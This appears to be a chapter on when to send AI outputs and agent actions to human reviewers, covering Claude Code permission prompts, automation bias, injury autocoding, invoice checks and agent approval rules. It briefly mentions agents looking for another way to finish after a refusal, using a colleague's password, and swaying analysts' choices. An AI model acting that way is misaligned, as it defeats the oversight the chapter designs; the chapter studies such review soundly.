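Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment that did measure errors. Claude Code is a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software and can ask the user's permission before each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

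According to Anthropic's figures, only 143 testers (13.6%) refused permission for risky commands. An automated check that blocks such commands without waiting for the user stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A human reviewer is a poor backup for an automated check if both miss the same cases. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that one such check caught, but only 5% of those that it missed. Adding their decisions to the check's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

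Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 180 commands instead of 143, and still approved about 870.

It is also unclear whether long sessions caused the fall. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start and would have done badly at any point.

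Even with random positions, the cause might be expectation rather than tiredness. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how often prompts are dangerous, represented by the Beta(1, 1) prior from the audit calculations. After *n* safe prompts, the estimated chance that the next one is dangerous is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 1.9% after 50. A tester who reads a prompt only when the estimated risk is at least 5% would stop reading after 19 safe prompts, even without being tired. A break would help a tired tester but would not change this estimate. To separate the two explanations, researchers could place the dangerous prompt at random and give half the testers a rest beforehand.

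The setting was artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers on real projects, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that the automated check would replace most permission prompts by default.

Its data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen between the two, so the groups may have been doing different work.

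Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of the commands were bad. The number of users who have stopped reviewing is more informative. By June 2026, about half of the tool's command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

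When Claude instead presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans arrive less often than commands and at natural stopping points, and users can judge whether a plan is what they want. Some rejections are probably changes of mind, so the figure doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes. But it suggests that people who approve nearly every command still read plans and object to some of them.

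### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It can occur even when a reviewer stays alert and wants to be accurate.

Suppose each invoice reading gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. It averages 0 for correct readings and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If a share *p* of the readings are wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject a reading when the suspicion exceeds

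1 + ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ 2

| Readings that are wrong | Suspicion needed to reject | Errors missed | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer can tell right from wrong equally well in all three rows. When errors are rare, most readings that look suspicious are correct, so the reviewer needs stronger suspicion to justify rejecting one. Real reviewers may not adjust their threshold this much, but they may also look less closely when they rarely find errors.

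If missing an error is 50 times as bad as rejecting a correct reading, and 1% of readings are wrong, a reviewer does the least harm by rejecting readings with a suspicion of 1.3 or higher. The reviewer then misses about a quarter of the errors, instead of the 90% missed when both mistakes are equally bad, but also rejects 9% of the correct readings. Managers who criticise reviewers for every false alarm therefore teach them to reject fewer readings and miss more errors.

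Reviewers become less useful as an AI system improves. In the table, they catch 4.6 errors per 100 readings when 10% of readings are wrong, but only about 0.1 when 1% are wrong. At £4 a review, each error caught at the 1% rate costs about £4,000. The firm still ends up with fewer errors, but only because the system has improved.

A well-chosen review band, the range of confidence scores sent to human reviewers, helps because it gives them a mix of right and wrong answers. The best confidence score in Alves and Vermeersch's test produced such a mix.

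An auditor checking invoices with very high scores might find one error in a thousand, and will probably overlook others. If tests with known errors show that auditors catch 80% of them, the firm should divide its estimate by 0.8, so an estimate of 60 errors becomes 75.

### Seeing the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 259 US clinicians and tested whether hiding the machine's wrong answers would solve the problem.

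Each clinician read descriptions of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. It has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have more than one. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI help. For the other six, an AI model estimated the likelihood of each cause. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the model's estimates. For the other half, the researchers withheld every wrong estimate and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below are for the estimates that were wrong or withheld.

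| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong estimates led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those estimates stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. The difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

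When the model gave no estimate, the clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they could see an estimate. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed almost no increase in missed treatments, but they were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

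The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later mistakes. But tiredness doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, since unneeded treatments returned to their original level when the researchers withheld the estimates. The study used descriptions of patients instead of real patients, and the researchers knew the correct diagnoses when they chose which estimates to withhold. A real system wouldn't know the diagnoses, so it would withhold more correct estimates and show some wrong ones.

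The main lesson for setting a review threshold is that a reviewer's error rate can depend on how the case is presented. The cost rule includes *e*, the chance that an error remains after review. A firm that measures *e* on ordinary invoices may underestimate it for invoices marked "the system could not read this". Partly completed forms could also lead to errors. If the AI fills in two invoice lines and leaves a third for the clerk, the clerk may decide there is no third line. The firm should measure *e* on deferred cases, shown exactly as reviewers will see them.

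Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Awareness may not be enough. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians still missed more treatments even though they had to confirm, before continuing, that a withheld estimate gave no information about the diagnosis and that they should make their own assessment.

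### Making reviewers more reliable

One remedy is to hide the machine's answer from reviewers. The US Census Bureau's second matchers worked from scratch, so the original result could not influence them. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study from Rio de Janeiro, the auditors could see whether each pair had been counted as a match and only had to agree or disagree. They had not taken part in the original review, but seeing a wrong decision could still have influenced them.

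An accounts department could have reviewers type the amount from the invoice before they see the AI's reading. Suppose the AI misreads 3% of amounts and the reviewer misreads 1%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.03% of amounts, and software can flag the roughly 4% on which they differ. If the reviewer instead sees the AI's reading first and notices 70% of its errors, 0.9% of amounts will still be wrong. Both may still misread a blurred 8 as a 3. Typing also takes longer, so the department could reserve this method for large payments and audits.

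Another remedy is to plant known errors in the queue to measure what share of errors each reviewer catches. Normal work can't provide this measure because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 planted errors per reviewer. For someone who reviews 1,500 invoices a month, that is 4% of a month's work, or a smaller share of each month's work if the firm spreads the test over several months.

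Planted errors may also make reviewers more vigilant by making errors less rare. In the suspicion model, adding about four errors to every 100 readings raises the share of readings that are wrong from 1% to 5% and cuts the share of errors that reviewers miss from 90% to 68%. Anthropic's experiment did not test this prediction, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because catching a total of £1,780,000 for a box of printer paper would show only that the reviewer was paying some attention. The firm must also make sure that it never pays a planted amount.

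Changing tasks during the day might reduce boredom, but it would break up the runs of similar cases that clerks get through fastest. A reasonable compromise is to change tasks every hour or so and group similar cases between changes. A firm should check how this affects errors as well as speed.

The remedy with the most support from Anthropic's data is to ask people fewer questions. A filter that removes most of the safe commands will also let some dangerous ones through, so it helps only if people catch more of those that remain. If the filter passes on 90% of the dangerous commands, reviewers have to catch just over 15% of them to beat the 13.6% caught in the experiment. That is a small increase, and the filter would also save most of their time. If reviewers already catch 80%, the same filter would require them to catch 89%, and the firm should test whether they can before relying on it.

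## How should uncertain document outputs be routed?

An AI system that reads invoices may be unreliable on one field, on a whole document, or on every invoice with a new layout. A firm has to decide which of these units to send to a clerk. It also needs a confidence score for that unit, because an error rate that is tolerable for a field can be far too high for a document.

### Field, document or batch

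Suppose the system reads 20 fields from each invoice and gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that an invoice has no errors is

0.995²⁰ = 0.905

Nearly one invoice in ten therefore contains an error, even though the average field confidence is 99.5%. If the field scores are slightly too high and each field is right only 99% of the time, 18% of invoices contain an error.

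Two invoices with the same average confidence can need different checks. Suppose one has 20 fields at 98% confidence, and the other has 19 at 99.9% and one at 62%. Both average 98%, and their chances of being fully correct are 67% and 61%. But a clerk who resolves the 62% field on the second invoice raises its chance to 98%, while the first invoice needs a full reading.

Multiplying the field scores assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster in poor documents. Suppose 10% of invoices are bad scans with a field error rate of 4.1%, and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but 92.5% of invoices are fully correct, and three-quarters of the faulty ones are scans. A firm can avoid the assumption by having staff label whole documents as right or wrong, then calibrating a document score on those labels. It can also limit the score to the fields that matter. If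 only four fields affect a payment, all four are right on 98% of invoices.

Some faults affect a whole batch. If a supplier moves the order number to where the total used to be, the system may misread all of that supplier's invoices, many of them with high confidence. Finding the cause on one invoice and holding the rest is quicker than sending 40 of them to clerks separately. For ordinary errors, though, a batch is too large a unit for routing, because at 99.5% accuracy per field, only 0.7% of batches of 50 invoices would be free of errors.

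### From clerks to software at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics routes each code separately. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects hundreds of thousands of short descriptions from employers, such as one about a nurse who strained her back catching a patient. Each description gets six codes, for occupation, nature of injury, part of body, event, source and secondary source.

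Clerks once assigned all of these codes by hand. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes a test in which regional experts coded 1,000 past reports from scratch, with three experts working independently on each report. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most about 85%. Experts can disagree because some jobs, such as "firefighter/paramedic", fit two occupation codes.

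National staff then settled the disagreements, which gave the Bureau a set of reference codes. The table shows how often three methods matched them.

| Code | Clerks | First software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68% | 75% | 79% |
| Nature of injury | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Part of body | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Event | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Source | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| Secondary source | 79% | – | 85% |

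The first software added up weights for words and pairs of words, much as a match weight adds up evidence from fields. The neural network made 39% fewer errors than the clerks, averaged over the six codes. The comparison used the clerks' original codes from 2011, after automatic consistency checks and two levels of review. The network had learned from 1.2 million cases that clerks had coded or reviewed, but it could still outperform them, probably because different clerks make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over so many examples.

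Many of the wrong event codes had the first two digits right. Counting those codes as correct raises the clerks' accuracy from 52% to 82% and the network's from 70% to 87%.

If errors in the six codes were independent, the network would get all six right on only about 30% of reports, and the clerks on 12%. The Bureau can tolerate this because most of its statistics count one kind of code at a time, so a wrong event code doesn't affect the body-part counts. An accounts department can't tolerate an invoice with the right amount but the wrong bank account, because the payment would go to the wrong account.

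### How the Bureau chose what to automate

The software gives each code a probability, and the Bureau accepts the code if the probability is above a threshold. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how to find the threshold. For each possible value, staff take the software's code when its probability is above that value and the clerk's code when it isn't, then compare the results with the reference codes. They choose the value that gives the best overall quality.

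This method accounts for clerks' errors as well as the software's. If clerks' time were free, the earlier cost rule would accept a code whenever the software was at least as likely as a clerk to be right. Using the clerks' average accuracy, the threshold would be about 0.52 for events and 0.84 for body parts. Both thresholds would be lower if clerks also did badly on the reports that get low scores.

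The Bureau moved more slowly than such a rule would allow. In 2012 it began using the software only to check clerks' work. It then let the software assign a growing share of codes, and Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives these percentages:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Event | Source | Secondary source |
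|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

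The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no reasons for the falls in the automated share in 2020 and 2023. The 2020 fall coincided with the pandemic, and the 2023 fall with a comprehensive revision of the injury codes, which the Bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* dates to reference year 2023. The revision is a likely cause of the 2023 fall, because the automated share fell for all five injury codes but rose for occupation, which kept its old classification. In 2017 Measure had expected that new codes might force a return to manual coding until there were enough new examples to learn from, but the automated share fell by much less than that.

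It still made a large difference to the workload. The average across the six codes fell from 92% to 81%. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives the survey's volume as roughly 200,000 reports a year. At 200,000 reports, the number of codes left for people would rise from about 96,000 to 226,000 a year. An organisation that cuts its review staff to match a good year will have too few reviewers when the categories change.

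Staff may still review codes that were assigned automatically. The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) reports the 92% for 2022 and adds that staff then validated the codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells staff to review all automatic codes, according to the *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* chapter of its methods handbook.

Validation could even do harm, because a clerk who replaced the software's event code whenever the two disagreed would lower accuracy from the network's 70% to the clerk's own 52%. Reviewers need a better reason to overrule the software than a different first impression. The Bureau's staff can get one by contacting the employer, and Measure told Nextgov in 2019 that automation had given them more time to do so (*How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data*).

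The Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses the software. It now runs on a fine-tuned language model, which the Bureau retrains every year, so the 2017 error comparison describes an earlier version.

Other government software has left more cases for people to code. *Feasibility and Reliability of Automated Coding of Occupation*, an older test for a study of retirement, found that a federal program called NIOCCS coded only 60% to 72% of cases, whereas a professional coder could code at least 95%. On detailed codes, the program and the professional agreed with a kappa of just under 0.70.

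### Limits for financial documents

When one wrong fact can send money to the wrong place, a document's score has to cover every critical fact. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes scoring each document by the chance that all its critical facts are right. A fact includes the unit, sign, period and company as well as the number, so a profit of 5,660 is wrong if the software misses a heading that gives the amounts in thousands.

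The proposal sets a separate error limit for each kind of critical fact, because a good average can hide a serious failure. If a score gives equal weight to 20 fields, a system that always gets the bank account wrong and everything else right scores 95%. A system that gets each field right 94% of the time scores lower.

The firm also caps the share of documents, or the hours of work, that it can send to reviewers. Among the thresholds that satisfy all the limits, it picks the one with the lowest total of

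expected loss from accepted documents + expected loss after review + λ × cost of review

where λ sets how much weight review costs get. Suppose a firm can review at most 20% of its invoices, and will accept wrong amounts on at most 0.5% of automatic payments and wrong bank accounts on at most 0.1%. The invented error rates below are upper confidence limits from a labelled sample.

| Threshold | Sent to review | Wrong amount | Wrong account | Result |
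|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8% | 1.2% | 0.30% | Too many errors |
| 0.95 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.10% | Too many wrong amounts |
| 0.99 | 31% | 0.4% | 0.08% | Too many reviews |

No threshold qualifies, so under Lonkar's rule the firm may not automate these payments. It could hire more reviewers, improve the system, or apply to automate a narrower set of documents, such as digital invoices from known suppliers. If a threshold had qualified, the firm would have locked it and tested it once on documents it had not used before. If the test had gone badly, the firm could not have relaxed the threshold in response.

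Testing more error limits requires a larger sample. An error-free sample must contain 2,995 documents to show with 95% confidence that one error rate is at most 0.1%, and about 4,940 to show with the same confidence that seven error rates are all at most 0.1%. Invoices from one supplier tend to share errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of invoices from different suppliers.

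Lonkar did not test the proposal on any system and reports no study of human reviewers, so we don't know whether a real system could meet such limits with an affordable amount of review. Refusing to automate is still a useful addition to the cost rule, which always produces a threshold, even for a system nobody should trust with payments.

### Checks that need no confidence score

Some errors make a document internally inconsistent. For example, an invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous one plus money in, minus money out.

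Checking a bank statement's arithmetic can reveal a misread payment, however confident the software was. In one of Lonkar's made-up statements, the balance is 2,610,250 before a payroll payment of 480,000 and 2,130,250 after it. If software reads the payment as money coming in, the expected balance is 3,090,250. That is 960,000 more than the printed balance, exactly twice the payment, which suggests that the software got the sign wrong but read the digits correctly.

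A failed arithmetic check doesn't prove that the software made a mistake, since the supplier may have added up the invoice wrongly. Rounding and unusual discounts also cause false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 invoices have a wrong total, and the check flags 90% of those and 2% of the correct ones. Clerks then receive 2,880 invoices, of which 900, or 31%, contain an error. Checking 2,880 invoices at random would find about 29 errors.

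Passing an arithmetic check is weaker evidence than failing one, because two errors can cancel out and a language model might alter an unclear figure to make the sum work. Lonkar therefore wants systems to store the text exactly as printed, separately from any cleaned-up value, and to link both to their place on the page. If the printed total is illegible, the system should record that rather than supply the total implied by the other figures.

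Date checks catch impossible values, such as 31 April or a due date before the invoice date, but they miss a 13 May that should be 18 May. They also cannot show whether 03/04 means March or April unless the firm knows which convention the supplier uses.

Comparing a document with a register can catch errors that look plausible. If the bank account on an invoice differs from the supplier's account on file, the software may have misread it, the supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be attempting fraud. A person should review the invoice in all three cases. The comparison is record linkage, because the supplier's name may appear differently in the two places. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses software this way for its count of fatal injuries. According to the Department of Labor, the programs match the count to safety inspectors' files and news reports to find missing or inconsistent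 entries. Staff receive the results as spreadsheets once or twice a year.

Such checks catch few errors of judgement. The clerks' injury codes had already passed automatic consistency checks, yet 48% of the event codes were wrong. A strained back is as consistent with a code for a slip without a fall as with one for overexertion, so a consistency check can't detect that a clerk chose the wrong one.

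Other checks can also supplement a confidence score. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, using a model to sort hospital notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal and hip problems. The system accepted a category only if the confidence was high enough, the symptoms in the note supported it, and the language of the note raised no warning.

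On 5,000 past records, accepting all of the model's answers gave 71.5% accuracy. With the three checks, the system accepted 72.3% of the records at 84.4% accuracy. If the model's answers were the same in both cases, the 1,385 deferred records contained about 860 of the 1,425 errors. Clinicians would find an error in roughly six of every ten notes they reviewed, which is a good use of their time. But about 560 of the accepted categories were wrong, nearly one in six, which is far too many for records that nobody else will check. No clinicians took part in the routing in this test.

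### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer should see the original image with the relevant part marked, and enough of the surrounding page to notice a wrong row or column. Lonkar would also show the exact text, the value the software derived from it, the confidence score and the result of any consistency check. For the payroll payment, the reviewer would see "(480,000.00)" on the page, where the brackets mean money going out, next to a positive 480,000 in the software's output. The reviewer could then tell that the software read the digits correctly but misinterpreted the brackets.

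The screen should also give the reason for the referral. A reviewer who reads "The balance is out by 960,000" knows where to look, whereas "low confidence" could mean a blurred digit or an unfamiliar layout. But a specific reason could draw attention away from other errors on the page, so if the firm wants the whole document checked, it should make that a separate step.

It is less clear whether reviewers should see the machine's answer and probability from the start. Another Bureau program sends state coders up to two suggested occupation codes with their probabilities. The software uses a threshold to select which suggestions to send, and the coder decides which code to assign.

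In *Note to Reviewer*, Kaplan (2021) describes an experiment the Bureau designed to compare ways of presenting a program's suggestions. Online workers would each choose job titles for 24 fictional injury reports. Some would see the suggestions before choosing, and others afterward, with a chance to change their answers. The suggestions would come with probabilities, ranks, or neither. Some workers would read that the program was highly accurate, and others that it might make mistakes. A control group would see no suggestions.

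In half the cases the program would give its best ratings to implausible suggestions, which would show whether people follow a number against their own judgement. The note is a request for approval, so it contains no results. The design always puts the reports with missing job details in the second half, so it would be hard to tell the effect of missing details from that of tiredness or practice. A firm could run a smaller version with its own clerks, using documents with known answers, shown in random order.

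Reviewers need to be able to confirm a value, correct it, mark it as unreadable, or pass it to someone else. Lonkar proposes that the firm record which option they chose, why, and how long it took, and count the correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 referred readings are wrong. A reviewer corrects 240 of them, misses 60, and wrongly changes 35 of the 700 that were right. The error rate after review is 9.5%, compared with 6% if only the missed errors are counted, and the firm should use the higher figure in its cost rule. If the firm counted only changes, it would find 275 and might mistake them all for corrections.

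## How should an AI agent's actions be routed?

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, such as opening files, changing records and sending payments. Suppose a firm's ledger shows a supplier's invoice as £1,730 because someone misread the 8 in £1,780. A manager asks an agent to correct the entry and pay the invoice, which takes eight steps:

1. Find the invoice.
2. Read the amount.
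3. Compare it with the purchase order.
4. Correct the ledger.
5. Look up the supplier's bank account.
6. Draft the payment.
7. Release the payment.
8. Email the supplier.

If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right when the earlier ones were right, it completes all eight steps correctly 92% of the time. An early error can also ruin the result even if the agent makes no further mistakes. If it opens last month's invoice, which the firm has already paid and which was for the same amount, it can carry out the next seven steps perfectly and still pay the supplier twice.

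The steps also differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. A clerk can restore a ledger entry in a minute, but nobody can unsend an email, and the firm may never recover a payment.

Waiting for approval is also more disruptive, because the agent can't start the next step. In the earlier queue example, a reviewer who was busy 90% of the time kept each case waiting 45 minutes on average, so eight waits would add six hours to the task. Unlike a census record, an agent can also react to review. If a reviewer refuses one action, the agent may look for another way to finish the job.

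### Reviewing the plan, each action or the result

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, reviews the results afterwards, or lets the agent run until a warning sign appears. A firm can also review the plan before the agent starts.

The table uses invented figures to compare these review points for 1,000 invoice tasks. Without review, 60 tasks would go wrong: 20 because of a bad plan, 30 because the agent relied on wrong information, such as the wrong invoice, and 10 because of a mistake in the payment details. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors visible at each point, except when approving every action, where the catch rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

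| What the reviewer sees | Reviews | Errors stopped before payment |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 1,000 | 16 |
| Every action | 8,000 | 8 |
| The draft payment, with the invoice and purchase order | 1,000 | 48 |
| The finished task | 1,000 | 0 (48 found afterwards) |

Reviewing the draft payment works best because the evidence is complete and no money has been sent. Reviewing the plan as well would stop only about three more errors. Reviewing the plan is more useful for a long task, where a misunderstanding could waste days of work. Reviewing the finished task is enough when every step is easy to undo.

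In plan review, the agent can also influence the reviewer, a weakness that the table leaves out. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent on a statistical analysis. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. People reject many of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they may not be rejecting the right ones.

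An agent should not lose its work when it pauses for approval. *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for running personal agents, saves the proposed action, its details and the agent's reason for it, then resumes when the user answers. A firm should also check that the facts still hold before the agent resumes, since a colleague may have paid the invoice in the meantime.

People who supervise agents often move from approving actions to watching for trouble. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although the data don't show whether it asked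 at the right moments.

### How much review did agents need in clinical audits?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review an agent needs to reach a set level of reliability. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, gave 16 agents 750 clinical audits each. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the scan and the relevant blood tests in the patient's record, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence as a percentage.

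Review came only at the end. If the agent's confidence was below a threshold, the audit would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted audits + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

No clinician took part, so the researchers assumed that review would give the right answer 90% of the time. For each agent, they used 375 audits to choose the threshold that required the least review while keeping reliability at least 5 points above the target. They then tested that threshold on the other 375 audits. An agent qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit for its reliability in the test was at or above the target.

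The main comparison is between two agents with nearly the same accuracy on the first 375 audits. The target was 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Sent to review, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Reliability with review, second half | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence limit | 79.7% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its discrimination score was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5.

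Both review shares seem high for a 76% target. Perfect review of a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits would raise its accuracy from 72.8% to about 83%. Even with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, random review of 19% would reach 76% on average. The shares are high mostly because of the margin, which required the threshold to reach 81% accuracy on the first half. Random review would have had to cover about 48% of either agent's audits to reach 81%, so using confidence reduced the share reviewed by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

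The gap between the two agents depends heavily on the assumed quality of review. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other assumptions:

| Assumed success rate of review | GPT-5.4 sent to review | Sonnet 5 sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The gap almost disappears if reviewers are perfect. The figures also use the same success rate for every audit, although the audits sent to review are probably harder than average. A hospital would need to measure its own reviewers on those audits before using these figures.

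The two agents may not have been equally accurate either. The study's breakdown of the second half by verdict implies that Sonnet 5 was about 75% accurate and GPT-5.4 about 69%. With only 375 audits in each half, accuracy can differ by a few points by chance, so the near-tie in the first half is weak evidence that the agents were equally accurate.

### What a 76% target means

A target of 76% allows almost one final answer in four to be wrong. Two of the other agents, built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, were 75.7% accurate on the first half without any review. In the second half, 264 audits met Sonnet 5's threshold and were accepted without review. Based on the published figures, about 43 of those were wrong. Some of the wrong answers will cancel out if a hospital only wants to know how often kidney injuries follow scans, but not if a doctor uses the audit to decide how to treat a patient.

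The benefit of automation shrank quickly as the target success rate rose. At a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 needed human review on 41.6% of audits and GPT-5.4 on 59.2%. At 85%, all 16 agents needed review on more than 90% of audits. No threshold could raise the success rate above 90%, because that was the reviewers' assumed success rate.

At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 agents qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every audit to review. Its stated confidence took five different values, so it had few possible thresholds. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of audits to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the 5-point margin and 46% qualified without it, because a threshold that barely passes on the data used to choose it often fails on new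 data.

An agent can also reach the correct answer through a faulty process. About 22% of the runs had a serious fault of this kind, such as missing a required step. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the share sent to review rose from 39.2% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.6% to 41.6% for Sonnet 5. Process matters at least as much in accounting, where an agent might pay the right amount after using a colleague's password. A check of the amount alone would not catch this.

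The researchers also tried a rule that sent every "not enough data" and "medically ambiguous" answer to review, regardless of confidence, and used a threshold for the rest. This sent slightly fewer audits to review on average, 48.9% compared with 53.0%, because those answers were wrong about half the time. The researchers had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time. The type of output can be as useful for routing as the agent's confidence in it.

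These agents only read records and gave an answer, so Chatrath and colleagues could save each run and try many thresholds on it. That wouldn't work for approvals during a task, because an approval or refusal changes what the agent does next. Each approval policy would need new runs, and the researchers leave that test to future work.

### Routing by consequence

An agent that can change things needs a rule based on consequences as well as confidence. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent should stop for a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An irreversible or over-limit action therefore goes to a person even when confidence is high.

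The earlier cost rule leads to much the same policy if the cost of an error varies by action. Suppose a review costs £4 and the reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors. Review is worthwhile when

chance of error × 0.8 × cost of an error > £4

A wrong ledger entry might cost £2 to fix if the monthly reconciliation catches it, which happens 95% of the time, and £200 otherwise. The average cost is £11.90, so review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 42%. For a payment of £1,780 that the firm can't recover, the threshold is 0.28%. For a payment of £50,000 it is 0.01%, and the firm would need about 30,000 error-free payments to show that its agent was that reliable. It makes more sense to have a person approve every large payment.

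An agent also needs limits on what it may do at all. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes checking each action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and asking a person about anything on neither list. For the invoice task, the result might look like this:

| Action | If it is wrong | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and purchase order | Nothing has changed yet | Proceed |
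| Correct the ledger | A clerk can restore the old entry | Proceed |
| Draft the payment | A clerk can delete it | Proceed |
| Release the payment | The money may be lost | Ask a person |
| Email the supplier | Nobody can unsend it | Ask at the same time as the payment |
| Change the supplier's bank account | Future payments may go astray | Refuse, as outside the task |

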